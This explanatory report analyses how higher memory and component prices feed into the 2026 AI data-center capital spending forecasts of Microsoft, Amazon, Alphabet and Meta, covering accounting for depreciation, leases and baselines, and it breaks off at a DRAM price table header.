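# Rising memory and hardware prices in Big Tech's 2026 AI capital spending

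## What the money buys and why prices matter

On 29 April 2026, Microsoft forecast about $190 billion of capital spending for the calendar year. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, attributed roughly $25 billion of that to "higher component pricing", meaning higher prices for parts such as memory, storage and processors. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta (Facebook's parent) together expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers, according to *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026).

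These four companies (the "big four") are the largest hyperscalers, companies that run computing at very large scale. Investors and journalists often use the companies' spending forecasts to measure how much computing they are about to add, but this works only while prices are stable. Judging a figure like Microsoft's requires some knowledge of accounting and of what a data center contains.

### Capital expenditure and how it reaches profit

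Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that a company will use for more than a year. For a hyperscaler, that means land, buildings, electrical equipment and servers. Electricity, wages and repairs are running costs, which reduce profit in the year they arise. The company instead records a server as an asset and deducts part of its cost from profit in each year of its expected life, a yearly charge called depreciation.

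Microsoft uses straight-line depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost equally over its useful life. According to its annual report for the year to June 2026, it depreciates servers and network equipment over two to six years and buildings over five to 15 years, but does not depreciate land. A $120,000 server with a six-year life therefore reduces profit by $20,000 a year. At $100,000, the same server would reduce profit by about $16,700 a year.

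Capital spending reduces profit with a long lag. In January to March 2026 Microsoft's capex was $31.9 billion, but Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q3* shows only $10.2 billion of "depreciation, amortization, and other" for the quarter. Even that figure overstates the charge for equipment, because it includes amortization, the equivalent charge for intangible assets such as acquired technology. Most of the depreciation in a given quarter is on assets bought in earlier years, at earlier prices. Expensive memory bought in 2026 therefore has little effect on 2026 profit, but it continues to reduce profit for as long as the servers last.

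### Inside an AI data center

The data center industry measures a site's size by its electrical power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power: $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including the building, mechanical and electrical equipment, construction labor and land. Its estimate per gigawatt of total facility power is lower, at about $30 billion, because cooling and other overheads use some of the electricity, so each gigawatt entering the site supports fewer servers. Unlike the $30 billion for computing hardware, this figure covers all capital costs. Cost estimates are directly comparable only if they use the same measure of power.

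The outer layer is the building and its power supply. Substations and transformers deliver electricity at a usable voltage, batteries and generators supply power when the grid fails, and cooling equipment removes heat. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports estimates by the research firm Bernstein that mechanical and electrical systems account for nearly a third of total spending. Generators and turbines account for about 6%, transformers 5%, backup power supplies 4% and cooling 4%.

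The racks inside are tall cabinets full of servers. A modern AI rack can work almost as one machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, links 72 AI processors. AI processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do the arithmetic for training and running AI models, and each has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mounted beside it. Ordinary processors (CPUs) prepare data, coordinate the GPUs and run conventional software. They use DRAM, the more familiar kind of working memory. Solid-state drives hold data that the servers need quickly. Hard disks, which store data magnetically on spinning platters, hold most of the data at a lower cost per byte.

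Switches, network cards and cables connect all this equipment. Bernstein puts switches at around 3% of the budget and storage at 1–1.5%. Memory is a much bigger item. Deloitte estimates that it makes up about a quarter of the parts cost of certain high-end AI racks. Hyperscalers do not always see that cost as a separate line, because HBM usually comes as part of an AI processor and is included in the processor's price.

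Servers, drives and network equipment last a few years, while a data center's building can last decades and the land does not wear out. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the estimated life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years.

Epoch AI modeled the yearly cost of owning and running a one-gigawatt site. The model converts each purchase into an annual cost that covers the asset's loss of value over its life and the return investors require. Each dollar spent on servers or networking adds 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on buildings adds 13 cents. The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year, but it would cost about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

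Yearly cost and construction cost are easy to confuse. Deloitte writes that servers account for about 60% of the $38 billion needed to build a one-gigawatt facility, but in the Epoch AI analysis it cites, the 60% is a share of the total cost of ownership, which also includes electricity and other running costs. Servers wear out sooner than buildings, so they make up a larger share of yearly capital cost than of construction cost.

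Microsoft divides its capex into "short-lived assets", mainly processors and servers, and long-lived assets such as data center sites. Short-lived assets were roughly half of capex in July to September 2025, as CIO Dive reported, about two thirds in January to March 2026, and roughly three quarters in July to September 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Microsoft may be filling its buildings with more machines, but higher server prices also raise the share. For example, if a company spends $50 on servers and $50 on buildings, and server prices then rise by 20%, the same purchases cost $110, of which servers are $60, or 55%. The treatment of leases, discussed below, also affects the share.

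### DRAM, HBM and NAND flash

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a computer's fast working memory. It holds whatever the processor is using and loses its contents when the power goes off. In ordinary servers it comes on plug-in modules, mostly of a type called DDR5. Micron's *Form 10-K* for the year to August 2025 describes a 128-gigabyte DDR5 module.

HBM consists of DRAM chips stacked on top of one another, with electrical connections running vertically through the silicon. The stack sits next to the AI processor, moves more data per second than other types of memory and uses less power. With ordinary memory modules, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data, because it can do arithmetic faster than they can supply the numbers. Stacks of 12 chips made up most of Micron's HBM shipments by the summer of 2025.

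NAND flash keeps its contents without power and is much cheaper per byte than DRAM, which makes it suitable for storage even though it is slower. A solid-state drive combines NAND flash with a controller chip and the software that manages it. These drives are faster, smaller and more reliable than hard disks and use less power.

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM and HBM. All three also make NAND flash, as do two other large producers, Kioxia of Japan and Sandisk of the United States. Standard memory is close to a commodity. A server maker can usually replace one supplier's DDR5 module with another's, so in normal times no seller can charge far more than the rest, and in a shortage prices rise for every buyer at once. Deloitte reports that the cost of DRAM for AI servers roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

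Memory has a contract price and a spot price. Large buyers negotiate contract prices with the makers, typically for a quarter at a time. Traders and smaller buyers pay spot prices for immediate delivery of modest quantities. Spot prices move daily, and they can rise far above contract prices when supply is short or fall first when it eases. Hyperscalers buy mainly under contract, so if the spot price of a module doubles in a month, a hyperscaler's bill may not change until the next negotiation, and it may then rise by less. A rise in the spot price is therefore a poor basis for estimating what a company paid for memory.

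### Leases, free cash flow and return on invested capital

Hyperscalers also rent data centers, and whether a lease counts toward capex depends on its accounting class. A finance lease gives the tenant most of what an owner would have, for example by running for most of the building's life. An operating lease is closer to ordinary renting. Microsoft includes the full value of a finance lease in capex in the quarter the lease begins and excludes operating leases.

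Whether a lease counts as a finance lease or an operating lease depends partly on how long the company expects the building to last. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building expected to last 15 years, but only 60% of the life of one expected to last 25. Microsoft's July 2026 change therefore means that more of its future data center leases will count as operating leases and be left out of capex, although the company gets the same buildings. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft took on $24.6 billion of finance leases and $4.6 billion of operating leases, and it had signed a further $329.1 billion of leases, mainly for data centers, that had not yet begun.

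Free cash flow is cash from operations minus cash spent on property and equipment. In January to March 2026, Microsoft's operations brought in $46.7 billion and it paid $30.9 billion for property and equipment, which left $15.8 billion. Its capex for the quarter was $31.9 billion, including $4.7 billion of finance leases, for which it did not pay up front. The other purchases came to $27.2 billion, which is $3.7 billion less than the cash it paid, because Microsoft does not always pay for goods in the quarter it receives them.

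American accounting rules do not define free cash flow. Deloitte's *4.11 Presentation of Free Cash Flow* reproduces guidance from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, which describes the subtraction above as the typical method. Some companies adjust it further. National Law Review's *Free Cash Flow Under the Microscope* (2026) covers 238 cash flow measures from large American companies, which include 562 adjustments. Even the typical method leaves out repayments of finance lease debt, because they count as financing. Microsoft made $3.1 billion of these repayments in the year to June 2026.

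Return on invested capital is after-tax operating profit divided by the capital invested in the business. A company that earns $15 a year on $100 of capital has a return of 15%.

### The same bill for three different purchases

If a buyer spends $10 million on 100 servers one year and $12 million on servers the next, the 20% increase may reflect more servers, better servers, or higher prices for the same servers.

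Suppose the servers last five years and each original machine earns $35,000 a year after running costs. Suppose also that a "better" server does 20% more work and earns 20% more. The table leaves out tax and measures the return against the purchase price.

| Order | Servers | Price each | Yearly depreciation | Yearly profit | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original order | 100 | $100,000 | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | 15% |
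| More servers | 120 | $100,000 | $2.4 million | $1.8 million | 15% |
| Better servers | 100 | $120,000 | $2.4 million | $1.8 million | 15% |
| Same servers, higher price | 100 | $120,000 | $2.4 million | $1.1 million | 9.2% |

Capex and depreciation are identical in the last three rows. Only the final row includes a price effect, meaning extra spending because the same parts cost more than before. Higher prices lower the return because depreciation takes up more of the income and the buyer has more capital tied up. The buyer can restore the 15% return by charging customers 20% more, if they will pay it.

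Actual orders mix all three. Buying 110 servers at about $109,000 each again costs $12 million, but part of the increase comes from volume and part from price. The two are even harder to separate when the machines also improve. A new server may cost more because it contains twice as much memory or because each gigabyte costs twice as much, and it is impossible to tell which from the price of the whole machine.

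Outsiders seldom get the quantities they would need to separate higher prices from larger purchases. Microsoft reported adding about a gigawatt of capacity in January to March 2026, but a gigawatt measures electrical power, and newer processors do more work with the same power. Hood told an analyst on the April call that she had separated out the price component to give a sense of volumes.

Any such figure also depends on its baseline, the earlier date or plan from which the buyer measures the rise. Suppose the servers in the last row cost $100,000 each a year ago and $110,000 when the buyer drew up the budget. The price effect in the $12 million bill is then $2 million measured against last year's price, or $1 million measured against the budget.

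## How to read Microsoft's $190 billion forecast

In April, Microsoft forecast capex of about $190 billion for calendar 2026. It lowered the forecast to $175 billion in July because of an accounting change, and to $170 billion in October because some computing capacity will arrive in 2027 instead of 2026. The $25 billion for higher prices was part of the April forecast, and Hood did not say which earlier prices or plan she was comparing with.

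### The April call

On Microsoft's call with analysts on 29 April, Hood forecast capex of more than $40 billion for April to June, up from $31.9 billion in January to March. She attributed roughly $5 billion of the increase to higher component prices and some of the rest to finance leases, whose timing makes the quarterly figures uneven.

To reach the $190 billion forecast, Microsoft would have to spend nearly $118 billion between July and December, after $31.9 billion in January to March and a little over $40 billion in April to June. Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the bank UBS, put the second-half figure at about $120 billion and asked Hood how confident she was that Microsoft could get enough components. Hood said she felt "quite good" about it because much of the work was getting processors and storage in place, which she described as more short-term. She added that the part of the forecast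 due to prices, which she had separated out to give a sense of volumes, "leans more to short-term assets".

Without the $25 billion effect of higher prices, the same purchases would have cost about $165 billion, so Microsoft expected to pay about 15% more for them overall. Dividing the $25 billion by the full $190 billion gives 13%, which understates the increase because the $190 billion already includes it.

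Prices for the affected equipment must have risen by more than 15%, because the forecast also covers land and buildings, which contain little of it. Short-lived assets made up about two thirds of capex in January to March, and Hood expected a similar share in April to June. If that share held all year, Microsoft would spend about $127 billion on short-lived assets. If higher prices for these assets accounted for the whole $25 billion, the same equipment would have cost about $102 billion at the earlier prices, so its price would have risen by about 25%.

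### Where the $150 billion comes from

Before the April call, analysts' forecasts of Microsoft's spending averaged $154.6 billion. Hood then forecast $190 billion, which people often describe as an increase from $150 billion. The $150 billion may be a rounded version of the analysts' average. Hood gave no such earlier forecast on the call and did not present the $190 billion as a revision.

Microsoft's forecast was $35.4 billion above the analyst consensus of $154.6 billion, and $25 billion is about 70% of that gap. Measured from $150 billion, the gap is $40 billion and the share is about 63%. Neither gap measures a change in Microsoft's plans, because analysts set the consensus and Microsoft may have intended to spend far more than that all along.

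The 70% also depends on what analysts assumed about prices. Memory was already becoming more expensive, and some of them had probably allowed for that. If the consensus already included $10 billion for higher prices, price increases would explain only $15 billion of the gap, or about 42%, and larger purchases or other costs would explain the rest.

### How much of the growth since 2025 is price

Actual spending in the previous year is a firmer baseline than a consensus estimate. Microsoft's capex was roughly $118 billion in calendar 2025, so the April forecast implied an increase of $72 billion, or 61%. If the $25 billion is the effect of price increases since 2025, it accounts for about 35% of the increase, and spending would grow by about 40% without it.

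| Question | Calculation (in $ billion) | Answer | Baseline the answer requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much of the forecast is price? | 25 ÷ 190 | 13% | Whichever one Microsoft used |
| How much of the gap to the consensus is price? | 25 ÷ (190 − 154.6) | About 70% | The prices analysts had assumed |
| How much of the rise since 2025 is price? | 25 ÷ (190 − 118) | About 35% | Average prices in 2025 |
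| How fast would spending grow without the price effect? | (190 − 25) ÷ 118 | About 40%, against 61% with it | Average prices in 2025 |

Commentators can use the same $25 billion to attribute either 70% or 35% of "the increase" to higher prices, depending on the baseline they choose. Only the 13% figure, which is the $25 billion as a share of the full $190 billion forecast, is reliable without knowing Microsoft's baseline, and it does not explain why the forecast was so high.

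Hood's $5 billion figure for April to June gives some indication of the baseline. She described it as part of the increase over January to March, so it measures the rise in prices since that quarter. It is about an eighth of the $40 billion for April to June. If prices then stayed level, the same share of the $118 billion left for July to December would be due to higher prices, or nearly $15 billion. That brings the total to nearly $20 billion and leaves about $5 billion of the $25 billion unexplained.

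Further price rises in the second half could explain it. Price rises from before January could too, but they would add to the bill in every quarter, and even an extra 3% on the year's spending would come to more than $5 billion. Most of Hood's $25 billion seems to come from price increases after March, unless she expected prices to fall later in the year. This is only a rough guide, because the inputs are round numbers and the reasoning takes her wording literally.

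If it is right, the $25 billion probably understates the price effect since 2025. Deloitte reported that the cost of DRAM for AI servers roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, so Microsoft may already have been paying more by then, although its supply contracts could have delayed the effect. If the price effect since 2025 were $35 billion, it would account for 49% of the increase in spending, and spending would grow 31% without it.

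The remaining $165 billion also pays for land, buildings and leases, so even a correct growth rate at constant prices would not show how much computing power Microsoft added.

### July: the same plans, counted differently

On Microsoft's July call, Hood lowered the forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion. The forecast fell because Microsoft decided to assume that its buildings last 25 years instead of 15, which moved more of its future data center leases out of capex from 1 July. Hood said Microsoft's expectations for 2026 capex were otherwise unchanged.

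A 15-year lease worth $3 billion, for example, would have added $3 billion to capex under the old estimate and will often add nothing under the new one, although Microsoft pays the same rent. July's $15 billion reduction in the forecast therefore reflects a change in accounting rather than a cut in Microsoft's plans. The whole reduction falls in the second half of the year, because the new treatment applies only to leases that begin after June. Microsoft had spent $72.9 billion by the end of June, so its forecast for July to December fell 13%, from about $117 billion to about $102 billion.

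The change also affects profit and cash flow. Microsoft will depreciate buildings it owns over 25 years instead of 15, so a new $1.5 billion building adds $60 million a year to depreciation instead of $100 million. Hood expected only a minimal benefit to operating income in the year to June 2027.

Free cash flow may look slightly worse in later years. Rent on an operating lease reduces free cash flow, whereas repayments of finance lease debt do not. Classifying a lease as operating rather than finance therefore lowers capex when the lease begins and free cash flow while it runs.

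Comparisons with 2025 also need an adjustment, because Microsoft used the old treatment for all of that year. A forecast of $175 billion is 48% above 2025's $118 billion, but the like-for-like increase is still 61%, as it was in April.

The $25 billion is also a larger share of the lower forecast, about 14% instead of 13%, because Microsoft removed some buildings from the total and left the servers in. Component prices had nothing to do with the change.

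### October: capacity that arrived late

In October Hood lowered the forecast again, to about $170 billion. Herrera reports that capex for July to September was $45.2 billion and that Hood attributed the low figure to delays in capacity Microsoft expected from third parties. In July Hood had forecast more than $50 billion for the quarter. Analysts had expected $50.67 billion, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) by the Chinese news agency 财联社. The shortfall of about $5 billion matches the cut to the full-year forecast.

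Microsoft builds its own data centers but also rents processors from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in AI computing. AlphaSense's summary of the call mentions contracts for third-party GPUs that had slipped to the second half of Microsoft's fiscal year. Late deliveries probably lower capex because Microsoft treats some of these contracts as finance leases, which it records only when they begin.

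Reports about the suppliers support Hood's explanation. Neoclouds had fallen behind in building data centers, according to *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), an article on the Russian site ServerNews that cites Business Insider. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that IREN, one of Microsoft's suppliers, moved a target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027.

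Unlike July's change, October's actually reduced spending for 2026, but Microsoft will probably spend much of that money in 2027. Hood expected capex of more than $50 billion in October to December and faster growth over the next six months, as the delayed capacity arrives and Microsoft buys more processors.

The quarterly results fit the new forecast. Microsoft spent $118.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. Reaching $170 billion would require about $52 billion more.

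| Quarter of 2026 | Capex | Of which finance leases | Cash paid for property and equipment | Short-lived share of capex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–March | $31.9 billion | $4.7 billion | $30.9 billion | About two thirds |
| April–June | $41.0 billion | $5.6 billion | $35.8 billion | About two thirds |
| July–September | $45.2 billion | $7.4 billion | $39.4 billion | About three quarters |

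These announcements are easy to misread because they mix fiscal and calendar years. Microsoft's fiscal 2027 runs from July 2026 to June 2027, so the "first quarter" is July to September 2026 and the "second half" is January to June 2027. The capex forecasts of $190 billion, $175 billion and $170 billion are all for the calendar year.

Microsoft's $170 billion capex forecast covers calendar 2026, but the company reports by a fiscal year that starts in July. The "second half" to which the GPU contracts were delayed is therefore January to June 2027. The "first-quarter" capex of $45.2 billion covers July to September 2026. Subtracting it from $170 billion doesn't show that Microsoft will spend $125 billion over the next three quarters, because only one quarter of calendar 2026 remained. Hood's July statement that capex would grow in fiscal 2027 covers July 2026 to June 2027, so only half of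 that period falls within the forecast.

July's lease change also makes the October results harder to compare with the previous year's, because Microsoft counted leases differently in the two quarters. Its capex of $45.2 billion for July to September was 30% more than the $34.9 billion that the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported for the same quarter of 2025. If half of the $15 billion lease effect fell in the 2026 quarter, capex under the old treatment would have been about $52.7 billion and growth about 51%.

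The same adjustment affects the share of short-lived assets. 财联社 took the increase to about 75% as a sign that Microsoft was prioritizing equipment that quickly produces revenue. But three quarters of $45.2 billion is about $34 billion, or 64% of $52.7 billion. Measured against the larger total, the share would have hardly changed from the previous two quarters, and the increase would be a result of leaving buildings out.

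### The price effect since April

Hood did not update the $25 billion in July. She said the $41 billion for April to June included the effect of higher component pricing "as noted in our guide", meaning April's forecast, but gave no new amount for the quarter or the year.

In October, Hood again referred to higher costs. AlphaSense's summary and *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) both include higher memory and storage costs in the spending on short-lived assets, but neither gives an amount. Hood may have given one that both omit, but the last known figure is from April.

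Dividing $25 billion by $170 billion gives 15%, but this combines an April estimate of prices with an October forecast of spending. Component prices may have changed since April, and the delayed GPU contracts may have shifted some of the price effect into 2027. The original figures, $25 billion of $190 billion, at least come from the same forecast.

Hood attributed the $25 billion to "component pricing", which covers processors, storage and other parts as well as memory, though some accounts attribute it all to memory. She did distinguish between the two, since on the same April call she referred specifically to memory when explaining why higher PC prices would reduce Windows sales. Memory may still account for most of the $25 billion, including some that Microsoft pays for indirectly, because the price of an AI processor includes its HBM. Unless other components became cheaper, the $25 billion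 is an upper limit on the effect of memory prices, relative to a baseline that Microsoft hasn't stated.

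## How to compare the other companies' forecasts

Microsoft gave a dollar figure for higher prices. Amazon and Meta named prices as a reason for raising their forecasts but gave no separate amount, and Alphabet attributed its increases mainly to other causes. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the forecasts for January, July and October. The table adds the April forecasts and what each company said about prices.

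| 2026 capex forecast ($ billion) | January–February | April | July | October | What management said about prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | About 200 | About 200 | About 220 | About 220 | Dearer memory raised the July forecast; no separate figure |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 | Forecasts allow for supply chain inflation; no figure |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 | Component prices were the main cause of April's increase; July's release gave no reason |
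| Microsoft | 140+ (an estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 | $25 billion of the April forecast |
| Total | 640+ | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 | |

If a company gives a dollar figure for higher prices, you can calculate their share of its forecast, although the figure's meaning depends on the baseline. If a company names prices as the cause of an increase, the size of the increase roughly shows how much they added. Prices may also have added a lot to the forecast of a company that doesn't mention them.

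### Amazon and Meta: prices as a named cause

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts on 30 July that the company now expected to spend about $220 billion in 2026, up from about $200 billion. He attributed the increase to "the higher cost of memory", according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). *Amazon raises its 2026 capital spending forecast to $220B* (Drecksler, 2026) dates the earlier forecast to February.

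Jassy named no other cause, so the simplest reading is that memory added about $20 billion, which is 10% of the February plan and 9% of the new forecast. But both forecasts are approximate. If Amazon rounded each to the nearest $5 billion, the true increase could be from $15 billion to $25 billion. The $20 billion is also a net change, so if Amazon had postponed $5 billion of building work at the same time, memory would have added $25 billion.

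The baseline is Amazon's February plan, in which Amazon must have assumed some price for memory. If it already expected to pay more than in 2025, the $20 billion covers only the unexpected part of the rise, and the total price effect since 2025 is larger.

Most of the extra cost probably falls in the second half of the year. Fitzgerald's totals imply that Amazon spent about $100 billion from January to June, leaving roughly $100 billion of its original plan. If all the extra $20 billion came after June, Amazon would pay about 20% more than planned for its remaining purchases.

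It is also unclear what Jassy meant by memory. Later on the same call, he mentioned inflated prices for "memory and hard drives and SSDs" (solid-state drives), according to VectorShift's (2026) transcript. If his earlier remark also covered hard drives, the $20 billion includes more than memory. VectorShift's summary still gives the 2026 plan as about $200 billion, perhaps because Jassy repeated the February figure before giving the new one.

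Meta was less specific about the cause but gave some indication of its size. Its first forecast was $115–135 billion, and it attributed the growth over 2025 to investment in Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI division, according to KIRO 7 (2026). In April it raised both ends of the range by $10 billion. Meta (2026) said in its results release that the increase reflected higher component pricing and, "to a lesser extent", extra data center costs to support capacity in future years.

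If those two reasons explain the whole $10 billion, component prices account for more than half of it, or $5 billion to $10 billion. That is about 4% to 7% of $135 billion, the midpoint of the new range. Meta did not say whether it was building more or paying more for the same buildings, so some of the data center costs may also reflect higher prices, such as for electrical equipment or construction labor. As with Amazon, the baseline is an earlier plan, so these percentages do not measure the rise in prices since 2025.

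### Alphabet: no price effect in the explanation

On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February, its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, forecast 2026 capex of $175–185 billion, about double the $91.4 billion spent in 2025. She warned that supply, component prices and the timing of payments could change the reported figure, but did not say whether she expected prices to raise it.

Alphabet then raised the forecast twice. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi added $5 billion to the forecast to include investment related to Intersect, an energy and data center developer that Alphabet had acquired in March. An analyst asked whether the company's comments on capex allowed for inflation in the supply chain. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said "we're factoring that into any commentary we give" but didn't give an amount.

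In July, Ashkenazi raised Alphabet's forecast by another $15 billion and said this was "primarily due to an acceleration in the delivery of capacity", according to the transcript from AllMind. When an analyst asked how supply chain inflation would affect returns, Pichai said Alphabet takes higher input costs into account when it prices its services. Alphabet kept that forecast in October.

The word "primarily" suggests that other causes, possibly including prices, made up less than half of July's increase, or less than $7.5 billion. The price effect in the whole forecast could be larger. Servers that arrive early may also cost more than they did in 2025, and Pichai's answer in April suggests that the forecast already allowed for some inflation.

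Suppose two companies each pay $20 billion extra because memory prices rise. One includes the extra cost in its January forecast and never revises it. The other assumes steady prices, then raises its forecast by $20 billion in July and attributes the increase to memory prices. Both pay the same extra amount, but only the second company's forecast revision shows it. Alphabet may therefore be paying as much extra as Amazon.

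Meta's later changes are even less informative about the effect of higher prices. Meta (2026) raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion in July and described the range as "narrowed", without giving a reason. In the same release, it attributed a higher expense forecast to legal charges. It raised the bottom by another $5 billion in October. Companies often narrow a range late in the year because they know more about what they will spend. Higher prices could also have contributed, but the size of the changes doesn't show how much.

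### What the $725 billion total means

The widely reported total of $725 billion is the sum of the highest April figures: $200 billion for Amazon, $190 billion for Alphabet, $145 billion for Meta and $190 billion for Microsoft. The low ends of the ranges add up to $695 billion, and the midpoints add up to $710 billion. Some reports quote a midpoint for one company and a full range for another. ICTbusiness' *Meta Reported a 33 Percent Jump in Revenue in Q1* (2026), for instance, gives $185 billion for Alphabet. Using that figure instead of $190 billion lowers the total to $720 billion.

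Microsoft's lease change in July removed about $15 billion from the total without any cut in its plans. Counted the same way as in April, October's total of $720–740 billion would be about $735–755 billion, with a midpoint of $745 billion, compared with $725 billion in April.

Using midpoints, the like-for-like increase since April is about $35 billion, compared with $20 billion in the published figures. Amazon added $20 billion, Alphabet $15 billion and Meta $5 billion, while late deliveries reduced Microsoft's forecast by $5 billion. Amazon's increase, which Jassy attributed to memory, equals more than half of the $35 billion.

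The apparent jump earlier in the year is also misleading. Fitzgerald's January total of more than $640 billion includes an estimate of at least $140 billion for Microsoft. Replacing that estimate with Microsoft's April forecast would raise the total by as much as $50 billion, even if the company's plans had not changed. Alphabet and Meta together added only $15 billion to their forecasts between January and April, and Amazon added nothing.

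Larger totals may cover more companies. Fortune (2026) refers to more than $800 billion in commitments to data centers and AI infrastructure, but that figure covers "hyperscalers and cloud providers", a wider group than the big four.

### What each company counts

Even with the right dates and ranges, the four forecasts measure slightly different things. Amazon forecasts "cash capex", which is close to the cash it pays for property and equipment. For April to June, it reported $53.1 billion, while Rivkin's *Amazon.com (AMZN:NASDAQ)* (2026) gives gross purchases of $54.2 billion. The difference is probably money Amazon received from equipment sales and incentives.

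Alphabet also appears to use a cash measure. Its 2025 operating cash flow of $164.7 billion minus its capex of $91.4 billion equals the $73.3 billion of free cash flow it reported. Meta adds the principal it repays on finance leases to its cash spending, and this made up just under $1 billion of its $31.1 billion of capex in April to June. Microsoft instead counts the full value of a finance lease when the lease begins.

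If each company signed a $3 billion finance lease and repaid the principal evenly over 15 years, Microsoft's capex would rise by $3 billion immediately and Meta's by $200 million a year. Amazon's cash capex would not rise, and neither would Alphabet's if it counts only cash purchases.

The difference between reported capex and cash paid for property and equipment is large enough to affect comparisons. Microsoft reported $118.1 billion of capex for the first nine months of 2026 but paid $106.1 billion in cash, about 10% less.

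Amazon's $220 billion forecast is for cash capex, while Fitzgerald's quarterly capex figures for Amazon include finance leases, so the two aren't directly comparable. His figure for July to September is $78.7 billion, and his totals imply about $179 billion for the first nine months. Subtracting that from the forecast would leave $41 billion for the last quarter, little more than half of the previous quarter's spending. The actual remainder is larger, because the $179 billion includes leases that the forecast doesn't count.

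A company's capex can leave out most of the cost of a data center it only partly owns. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It has committed to invest its share, about $8.2 billion, and to lease the Louisiana site from 2029 and the Texas site from 2028. Meta does not report the other owners' share, about $32.8 billion, as its own capex, and Fitzgerald does not know whether Meta's 20% will count. Adding the full $41 billion to Meta's 2026 forecast would be wrong because the projects run over several years.

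Alphabet has two other costs that may not appear in its capex. It designs AI processors called TPUs and has begun selling complete TPU systems to customers. It builds up inventory for those sales, so higher memory prices for these systems raise its inventory costs rather than its capex. In July, Alphabet also planned to use more computing capacity from other companies until its own was ready. Ashkenazi said this would put modest pressure on profit margins, which suggests that Alphabet treats much of the cost as an expense. Microsoft probably classifies some similar contracts as finance leases and includes them in capex.

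### Why Microsoft's 13% does not apply to all four

Microsoft's $25 billion was 13% of its April forecast. Applying the same percentage to $725 billion gives about $95 billion. That estimate assumes, without support from the companies' statements, that all four buy the same mix of assets at the same times and measure prices from the same baseline.

The effect of higher prices on a company's capex depends on how much of it goes to equipment. Microsoft's $25 billion equals about a fifth of its likely spending on short-lived assets under the April forecast. At the same rate, higher prices would account for 10% of capex at a company that spends half of it on equipment, and 15% at one that spends three quarters. Amazon also builds warehouses and delivery facilities, which contain little memory. Fitzgerald puts capex at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, at $51.1 billion in July to September, so more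 than a quarter of Amazon's capex in those months went elsewhere.

Published equipment shares also need careful comparison. In July Ashkenazi said that 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and 40% to data centers and networking. In October she gave 65% for servers and networking and 35% for data centers. The increase from 60% to 65% does not show a shift toward servers, because only the October figure includes networking. If networking accounted for 5% in both quarters, the mix did not change.

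Higher memory prices can also raise costs by a larger percentage for companies that design their own chips. Amazon and Alphabet design many of their AI processors, which lets them avoid paying another chip designer's profit margin, so memory can make up more of each processor's cost. Suppose a processor contains $4,000 of HBM and the price of HBM rises by half, adding $2,000. A company that has its own design made for $10,000 would pay 20% more. A company that buys a finished processor for $30,000 would pay about 7% more if the seller passed on exactly $2,000, but the seller could also absorb some of the increase or add more than that.

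Finally, companies buy at different times. Jassy said Amazon starts spending on a data center about two years before installing servers, but typically buys the servers a few months before using them. Much of the construction spending was therefore decided earlier, while server costs can change quickly with memory prices, unless a supply contract fixes those prices.

Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion in the last quarter to meet its forecast (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). That is about a third of its total for the year. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, which leaves $49–59 billion, or 36% to 41% of its total. If component prices keep rising, Meta's later purchases could give it a larger price effect than Alphabet's, even if the two companies buy identical servers. Payments can lag deliveries, though, so some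 last-quarter spending may be for equipment delivered earlier at lower prices.

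## Why memory and other hardware became dearer

Contract prices for ordinary DRAM in October to December 2026 are about twice those in January to March, and about six times those in July to September 2025. NAND flash prices rose less. HBM, the memory most closely tied to AI, became cheaper in 2026 but will probably become much more expensive in 2027.

### The price record

In *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM, would rise 45–50% in October to December 2025 from the previous quarter. DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), which carries TrendForce's research, reports that they rose 93–98% in January to March 2026, again from the previous quarter.

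TrendForce forecast price increases of 58–63% for the second quarter of 2026 (*AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, TrendForce, 2026), 13–18% for the third (*AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26*, DRAMeXchange, 2026) and 10–15% for the fourth (*AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, Evertiq, 2026). All three sources also cover NAND flash. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) gives the NAND forecast for the first quarter.

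| Quarter | Ordinary DRAM, change on the previous quarter | Ordinary DRAM, multiple of the July–September 2025 price | NAND flash, change on the previous quarter |
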